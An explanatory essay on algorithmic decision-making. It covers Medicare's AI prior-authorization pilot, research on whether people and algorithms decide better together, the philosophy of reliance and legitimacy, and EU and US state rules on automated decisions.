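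Models trained on larger data sets may predict some outcomes better. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network, similar in design to a language model, on Danish records covering six million people. When it predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, it was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which half had died. Far fewer people that age die in the general population. If 2% died within four years, and the tool were equally accurate for those who died and those who lived, only about one in 15 of the people it flagged would die.

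### Medicare's new reviewers

Original Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR changed that in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and some nerve implants. Doctors must now either ask a technology company for approval before the procedure or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

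CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says the pilot targets services that have little or no benefit for some patients and a history of waste and fraud, and that it doesn't change what Medicare covers. The old process certainly missed some unnecessary treatment and paid for it. Spending on skin substitutes, one of the services, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). The pilot's software can approve a request by itself, but CMS says a licensed clinician makes every decision to refuse one.

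In Texas, Cohere Health reviews the requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there pass at the first submission and 84% pass after the company's physicians have reviewed the rest. So physicians approve more than half of the requests that the software doesn't, and about 16% of all requests fail. In private Medicare Advantage plans, less than 8% of requests failed entirely in 2024. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the pilot covers only services that officials already suspected of overuse.

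*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Senator Cantwell, describes long delays in the pilot's first months. Hospitals in the University of Washington's system waited 15 to 20 days for answers that CMS had promised within three. Other hospitals in the state said that patients now waited four to eight weeks for procedures, up from two. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income from refusals. She gives the example of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. Reviewers refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the request.

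The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records of Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of them, which show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF counts more than 20,000 refusals by two of the companies in the first three months, but *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 for two companies, based on the same release of records. Neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong.

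It is also unclear how much the AI is to blame. Many delays came from unfinished websites and a missing tracking number that doctors needed to be paid. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve everything until its software was ready. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, including one about 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter and another about "denial patterns that raise questions".

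Some doctors suspect the software. A Tulsa radiologist told KFF Health News that a request was refused because of numbness, though he had recorded four times that the patient had none. The head of the company that reviews Oklahoma's requests said he hadn't heard of such invented facts. An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology hardly matters. Without the companies' error rates, outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right.

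The companies' pay is a clearer problem. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request, up to 20% according to Terzo, and nothing for approving one. If a refused injection would have cost $1,000, the company could earn $200. Poor scores for accuracy and speed cut its payments by only 5% to 10%, EFF found, so a company with the worst scores would still get $180. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards, which include audits, one payment per patient for each service even if the doctor reapplies, and no payment for a refusal that is overturned when the doctor reapplies or appeals. That last safeguard depends on patients and doctors challenging refusals. In Medicare Advantage they appeal only about one refusal in ten, though most appeals succeed.

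The contractors who reviewed claims under the old system were paid only the cost of their reviews, so they earned nothing extra by refusing a claim. A company can now make money by refusing a treatment the patient needed, and as with bail, the records won't show what would have happened if the answer had been different. To find out, CMS could approve a random sample of the requests that the companies want to refuse and see how the patients do. In June a House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary budget that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

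## Do people and algorithms decide better together?

Medicare's pilot lets software approve a request, but only a clinician can refuse one. Courts, hospitals and colleges also use algorithms to advise a person who makes the final decision. The two are meant to correct each other's mistakes, since the algorithm is consistent and the person may know things that aren't in the record. But a person can improve on the algorithm only by recognising when it is wrong.

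### When overrides help

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The doctor is right about 700 of them and the algorithm about 800. Both are right about 600 and both are wrong about 100. They disagree about the other 300, where the algorithm is right 200 times and the doctor 100 times. The doctor then sees the algorithm's answers and makes the final decisions.

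| What the doctor does when they disagree | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the algorithm's answer | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides 90 times, at random | 30 | 60 | 770 |
| Overrides 90 times and is right half the time | 45 | 45 | 800 |
| Overrides 90 times and is right two thirds of the time | 60 | 30 | 830 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 100 | 200 | 700 |
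| Overrides only when the algorithm is wrong | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Each right override adds a correct decision and each wrong one removes one, so overrides help if more than half of them are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the person never rejects an answer that she and the algorithm both reached, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of her overrides are right and more than half of her switches to the algorithm's answer are right.

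A person who is less accurate than the algorithm will find it hard to be right in half of their overrides, and harder still as the algorithm improves. In the example, a doctor who overrides at random is right only a third of the time. If the algorithm were right about 950 patients, and its mistakes were unrelated to the doctor's, she would be right in only 35 of their 320 disagreements.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last column gives the share of overrides that were right, calculated from their published counts.

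| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | Algorithm alone | Together | Right overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, from bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
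| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors and the algorithm together did better than either alone in the last three studies but not in the other four. In those three, the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the algorithm. The large gain on spinal X-rays is based on seven doctors and 12 images. Five of the studies, including all four where the combination failed to do better, used a simulated algorithm.

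### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores on a task vary.

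On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below), roughly the drop from the 50th percentile to the 41st. But they scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone.

When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better, by 0.27. It did better by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of the decisions that courts, lenders and hospitals make are choices between fixed options.

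The other exception depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people did better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same screen layout and the same pool of participants for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Settling disagreements at random would give a result between the two solo scores, so the participants must sometimes have been able to tell when the AI had a bird wrong.

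Comparing a person and an algorithm working together with the better of the two alone is a harsh test, because nobody knows for sure in advance which will be better, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. But that can't explain a loss as large as 0.54, and the same pattern has appeared in newer research.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, mostly with different studies. Language models did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.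 The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

The experiments may understate how well people could work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

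The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference, but Berger and colleagues found that the effect seemed to depend on feedback. With explanations and feedback, human-AI combinations beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30, though the true figure could be zero. With explanations alone, they fell short by 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who has never seen the AI make a mistake. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition depends on feedback. The idea is promising, but it still needs an experiment, because no study in the set varied feedback at random.

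### Radiologists, physicians and admissions officers

Many of these experiments used online volunteers, who may not care about the task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also got an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. The researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions assessed have no definitive test.

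The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved, but they didn't combine it well with the predictions. The predictions improved diagnoses when they were close to 0% or 100% and made diagnoses worse when they were in the middle.

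Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. In their model, that error alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. The harm comes from the second error, which is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence from their own reading when both are based on the same image.

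Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow on the image raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI also reports 67%, because of the same shadow. The probability is still 67%, but a radiologist who counts the AI's report as new evidence will double the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The researchers then calculated who should handle each case. The calculation assigned most cases to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They estimate that radiologists with AI help would be the best choice for many more cases if they combined the AI's information with their own correctly. The AI dates from 2019, but a newer one would not stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice.

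Doctors using a language model also did worse than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. The effect of giving them the model could plausibly be anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

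The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez lists the researchers' proposed explanations, which include poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and rejection of correct suggestions. More than half of the doctors given the model had previously used it less than once a month, if at all, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing the model alone. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which software can do faster than a doctor with a time limit.

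A better procedure helped in a follow-up with 70 clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had the clinician and a customised GPT-4 each assess the case. The model then described where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The model alone scored between 87% and 90%. The procedure removed most of the gap between the clinicians and the model, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the model's score. These were written cases, though, with no patient to examine.

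In college admissions, algorithmic advice hardly seemed to affect decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a selective American university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

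Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected, which is a little strong. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so 0.42 points is about a tenth of the usual rate, and the data are compatible with an effect of about a quarter of that rate. The two scores were also usually close. The experiment suggests that the officers weren't simply following the score, but it can't show whether they were right to discount it, because admissions has no agreed correct answer.

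### Trusting too little and too much

Researchers have found many cases of people ignoring good advice and of people accepting bad advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on its forecasts, even when it still did better than the human alternative. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person.

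The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Their preference for its advice was weaker when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and weaker among those with forecasting expertise. Aversion is therefore most likely among experts who have their own opinion and have seen the system make mistakes. Dietvorst's team later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

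Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer despite available evidence that it is wrong. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told Radiology Today that professionals can show automation bias and automation neglect at once. The balance between the two varied widely across the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In the knee study, radiologists kept a wrong answer 84% of the time when the algorithm was right, and gave up a right answer 9% of the time when the algorithm was wrong. For growths in the colon, the figures were 23% and 36%. Advice to "trust the algorithm more" would have helped the radiologists but might have hurt the colon specialists.

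People's ability to spot an algorithm's errors seems to depend on what other information they have. In a study of a child-welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, staff were less likely to follow the risk score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff who take such calls can hear details that a score leaves out. But in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The managers who overruled hiring tests and most of the bail judges who overrode risk scores did worse than the algorithms, and neither group got much feedback.

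### Losing the skill

Overriding an algorithm well takes skill, and people may lose that skill if they use the algorithm all the time. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, some before the clinics introduced it and some after.

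Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

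The study had no control group of clinics without AI, so another change in the same months could have caused the drop. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in clinics with higher detection rates at the start, but chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because an unusually high rate is partly luck and usually falls the next time. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their ability and looked less carefully without the software. A few reminders might fix that, with no need for the retraining that lost ability would require.

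Norwegian researchers note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) that evidence from elsewhere is scarce. They add that some studies of routine practice have cast doubt on the gains that randomised trials found with the AI in use.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often the software is off. Suppose it adds six points to the detection rate when it is on, and doctors find six points fewer when it is off. A clinic that uses it for more than half of its colonoscopies has a higher overall detection rate than before, but patients examined without it do worse. The loss would also make doctors less likely to catch the polyps the software misses.

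### Four ways to divide the work

Most research has tested advice, where the algorithm recommends and a person decides. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. The evidence favours advice when the person gets feedback and either is about as good as the algorithm or has information it lacks. The evidence for advice is weakest when the algorithm is clearly better, but Everett's trial suggests that even then, a careful procedure can bring people close to the algorithm's level.

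In triage, the algorithm's own certainty determines who decides each case. Suppose an algorithm is nearly certain in 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, or 570. It is unsure about the other 400 and gets 60% of them right, or 240, for a total of 810. A doctor gets 80% of both groups right, for a total of 800. If the algorithm decides the 600 and the doctor decides the 400, they get 570 + 320 = 890 right, without anyone having to notice the algorithm's mistakes. If the cases that are hard for the algorithm are also hard for the doctor, and she gets only 65% of them right, the total falls to 830, which is still more than the algorithm gets right alone.

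Triage fails if the algorithm is often certain and wrong, as it may be after conditions change. Agarwal's calculations support triage, as does the MASAI trial, in which software decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed triage for radiology, along with other ways of giving AI and radiologists separate tasks, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. Vaccaro's 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, but the experiments that split the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. Some evidence counts against strict separation. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside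 their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

A second reader judges the case independently, and a fixed rule combines the two answers. This works when the two make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of only people or only AI systems. Berger and colleagues call gains of this kind well documented. The person contributes knowledge and a formula does the combining, a division of labour Dawes recommended in 1979. This takes more work than triage because someone has to judge every case. The judgements also have to be independent, and in Everett's trial the model's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the clinician's answers when the model had already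 seen them.

Full automation, with people checking a sample of the decisions afterwards, makes sense when the algorithm is clearly better and people can't tell when it is wrong, as with the fake hotel reviews. The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from the car lender whose software made more profitable loans than its underwriters. The lender sent some applications to people at random, which is also a good way to audit a system because it shows whether the software still does better than people.

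An audit has to be large to find rare mistakes. If inspectors check 500 random decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 errors per million decisions. Refusals are even harder to audit because of the selective labels problem, unless some cases that would have been refused are approved at random.

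## Is being right on average enough to justify trust?

If an audit shows that a system rarely makes mistakes, a hospital or lender has a good reason to use it. But someone the system has turned down may want more than a low error rate before accepting the decision.

Philosophers distinguish relying on something from trusting it. In a 1986 essay, Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been late, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never promised to keep time for them. By this distinction, people can rely on an algorithm but can't trust it. They can trust or distrust the agency that runs it, depending on whether the agency tests the system, answers complaints and makes up for mistakes.

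Accuracy is also different from legitimacy, which concerns whether an institution has the right to decide in a certain way. A court that convicted people without a hearing would act illegitimately even if all of them were guilty. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a test for tools that give advice. Suppliers must justify the advice in a way that convinces the people who receive it, and must actively look for counterarguments. It concludes that COMPAS, the commercial risk score, fails because its suppliers didn't address relevant criticisms.

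### Believing a method nobody can explain

The main argument for relying on opaque systems comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout applied this idea to Meehl's findings in a 2005 book on the psychology of judgement. Their "strategic reliabilism" holds that people reason well when they use their limited mental effort efficiently, apply it to important problems and choose methods that work in a wide range of situations. On this view, a parole board that ignores a more accurate formula is reasoning badly, however good its explanations sound. Even if the formula is only as accurate as the board, the board should use it, because that leaves more time for other problems.

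Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar argument in 2018 about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check by hand. Under their "computational reliabilism", a scientist can justifiably believe a simulation's results given enough evidence that it is reliable. That evidence includes tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world, results that hold up when the assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

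Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. A randomised trial then found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

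London's comparison with drugs sets a high standard for algorithms. Doctors accept a poorly understood drug because trials show that patients who take it do better, but most algorithmic decision systems have only been shown to predict accurately. The Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert meets the standard better than most because a trial found fewer deaths when it was used, although its designers can't fully explain why.

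Without an explanation, it is also harder to know where a method will stop working. Researchers understood why Epic's sepsis alert performed poorly only after they noticed that its inputs included doctors' own orders.

A further problem for reliabilism is that any method has many success rates. Suppose a diagnostic system correctly diagnoses 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, but a patient with a rare condition would be foolish to rely on it. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is closely related to a much older dispute about applying statistics to individuals.

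### What a 30% risk means for one person

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought that this person was certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life.

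Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer of the randomised trial, answered the medical version of this objection in 1952. If every patient is unique, he wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical", because no doctor could learn from earlier patients either. Recht compares the two arguments and places Meehl between them, but closer to Hill.

Both men had a point. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the groups have different rates. This is the reference-class problem. Imagine a 20-year-old with a job who is about to leave prison on parole. A table of past cases puts him in all three of these groups:

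| Group | People | Violated parole | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on parole | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| People with a job | 600 | 108 | 18% |
| People with a job who are under 21 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

All three rates are correct. "He has a 30% risk" can mean that 30% of people with the same recorded facts violated parole, which anyone can check. It can also mean that 30% is the right figure to bet on for someone who knows nothing else about him. The figure can't be a measurement of a tendency inside him, because he will serve this parole only once and either violate it or not.

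The Brier score from earlier, where lower is better, gives some help in choosing a group. Forecasting 30% for all 1,000 people scores 0.21. Giving separate rates to people with and without jobs lowers this to 0.188, and splitting those with jobs by age lowers it to 0.183. So the most detailed group is the best guide, as long as it has enough past cases. If only five past cases matched this man, a rate of 40% would have a standard error of 22 points.

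Hill's reply also applies to a parole officer who says she has seen this type before. She is also using a reference class, but nobody has counted its members or their outcomes. Allport's objection is stronger when the decision is a punishment or a restriction. If a judge jails 100 people because each has a 30% risk, about 70 of them are jailed for something they would not have done.

### The case against predicting people

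In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers prove otherwise. The definition excludes Robodebt, which applied a written rule, and software that grades essays by imitating human graders.

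"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages that found 47 possible examples, and studies eight of them in detail. These include COMPAS, the health-risk score that Obermeyer's team examined, and systems for hiring, lending and child protection. The paper reports concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. "Partial" sometimes means that a similar system had the flaw, so the pattern is less firm than it sounds. One reply is that human decision-makers have the same flaws, which is more convincing for some of the seven than for others.

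A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Software may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep her if she is moving to another city. A decision can also change the outcome. For example, high bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Judges rarely know the effects of their decisions either, but a college adviser can at least ask a student why she is leaving. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for evaluating these systems as interventions. Randomised trials do this, and they can test human decisions too.

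Another flaw is the use of proxy targets. Hiring software may predict how much a salesperson will sell, whether a flight attendant will stay a year or how clients will rate a tutor, but none of these fully captures good work. Managers use proxies too, such as how confident a candidate seems in an interview. Software's proxy is written down, so researchers can test it, but a bad one affects everyone the software scores.

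The Public Safety Assessment shows the effects of distribution shift. Its designers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool therefore overestimates the risk there, and courts detain too many people. A judge who moves from a violent city to a quiet county may make the same mistake, and bail judges get little feedback that would help her notice it. Wang and colleagues say that technical fixes can't remove any of the seven flaws they identify, but a court with enough local records could correct much of this one, as Ohlin did with his Illinois parole table.

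Some outcomes are also too hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. People struggle to predict them too, so this is a reason not to base decisions on prediction at all. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for decisions such as college admissions and research grants, where everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. They don't recommend lotteries for bail, where equal treatment matters more.

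Another of the flaws is the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which came up in the COMPAS dispute and affects judges as well as software. Wang and colleagues reply that people can debate what is fair while they decide, whereas software applies one definition to everybody. A committee may be able to debate fairness this way, but the bail magistrates whom Manchanda and colleagues studied often ruled differently on similar cases, which doesn't suggest a shared idea of fairness.

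People also need a way to contest mistakes, which requires an explanation, access to their data, and someone with the power to change the decision. Providing these costs money, which reduces the savings that make automation attractive. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory arrangement in any of the eight systems. COMPAS, for example, has produced wrong scores from incorrect criminal records, and defendants couldn't change the information it used. Judges' own decisions are easier to contest, since lawyers can argue the case and a higher court can review the result. But recruiters seldom explain why they reject a CV, so whether people can contest a decision depends more on the institution than on whether a machine makes it.

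Finally, people change their behaviour to get a better score. American officials once considered allocating kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given them less reason to look after their kidneys. Officials rejected the proposal partly for this reason. Job applicants try to impress human interviewers too, but a trick that raises an applicant's score works at every employer that uses the same formula. Some inputs, such as age and past convictions, are hard to fake.

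Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary, but they argue that developers who sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient should have to show that those claims are true. They set the highest standard for systems that impose burdens people can't avoid, such as detention, and a much lower one for a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

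This is a reasonable demand, but putting the burden of proof only on developers protects existing procedures that nobody ever had to justify. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm. Applying that test means comparing the system with the people it would replace.

### Whom people would choose

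Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between hypothetical deciders. Each respondent saw ten pairs, deciding either pretrial release or bank loans. Some pairs set a person against an algorithm. Each profile gave three figures:

- the rate of crime or loan default that resulted from the decider's mistakes
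- the share of white people it wrongly jailed or refused a loan
- the same share for minorities

The researchers drew the figures for people and algorithms at random from the same ranges, so neither performed better overall. Respondents still preferred the human, by 7.6 percentage points for release decisions (roughly 54% to 46%) and 4.3 points for loans. An algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 points lower than the human's to be equally popular.

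The crime or default rate had the largest effect on choices, and the gap between racial groups had the smallest. In the release scenario, respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap in false positives about as much as cutting both groups' rates by three points. When asked directly, though, about a quarter called fairness their top priority. Respondents had to work out the gap for themselves, which may have reduced its effect, but those who spent longer on the survey gave the gap no more weight. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) similarly found that support for algorithms that equalise results between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

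Respondents' beliefs about how people and algorithms perform in the real world strongly predicted which they chose. In the release scenario, about a third thought that algorithms were both fairer and better at preventing crime, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Those who thought this of human judges chose the human 63% of the time. This could mean that evidence would change people's minds, or that people who dislike algorithms also assume they perform badly. Republicans preferred the human judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

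The respondents judged deciders from outside, with reliable figures that real defendants never get, and the profiles didn't mention explanations or appeals. The study therefore can't show how much people care about the safeguards that Wang and colleagues want. Voters have sometimes cared about fairness more than these results suggest. In 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million that called the tools discriminatory. By contrast, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist says he would prefer the algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail hearing before an unknown judge.

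### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

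The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR could make its protection against automated decisions easy to avoid. In December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the bank signs the refusal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

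The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and the courts. These duties include risk management, data governance and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted earlier that year delayed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October only one had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands. The Act's ban on predicting, solely from profiling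 or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime has applied since February 2025.

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the main rules come from the states. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Rules in Colorado and California are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them.

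| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or personal data |
| Which systems | Those that materially influence a decision, even as advice | Those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
| Before the decision | Notice that the organisation uses such a system | Notice that also explains how the system works and how to opt out |
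| After a bad outcome | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review | Access to details of the decision on request, and a human appeal if the business offers no opt-out |

California's and Colorado's lists both include jobs, housing, lending, education and health care, and Colorado's also includes insurance and essential government services. California exempts some hiring and admissions tools from the opt-out if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

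The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review unusually carefully. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But a company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can correct wrong facts about themselves, such as their income, but not the score or prediction. They can't sue under the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a summary of the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

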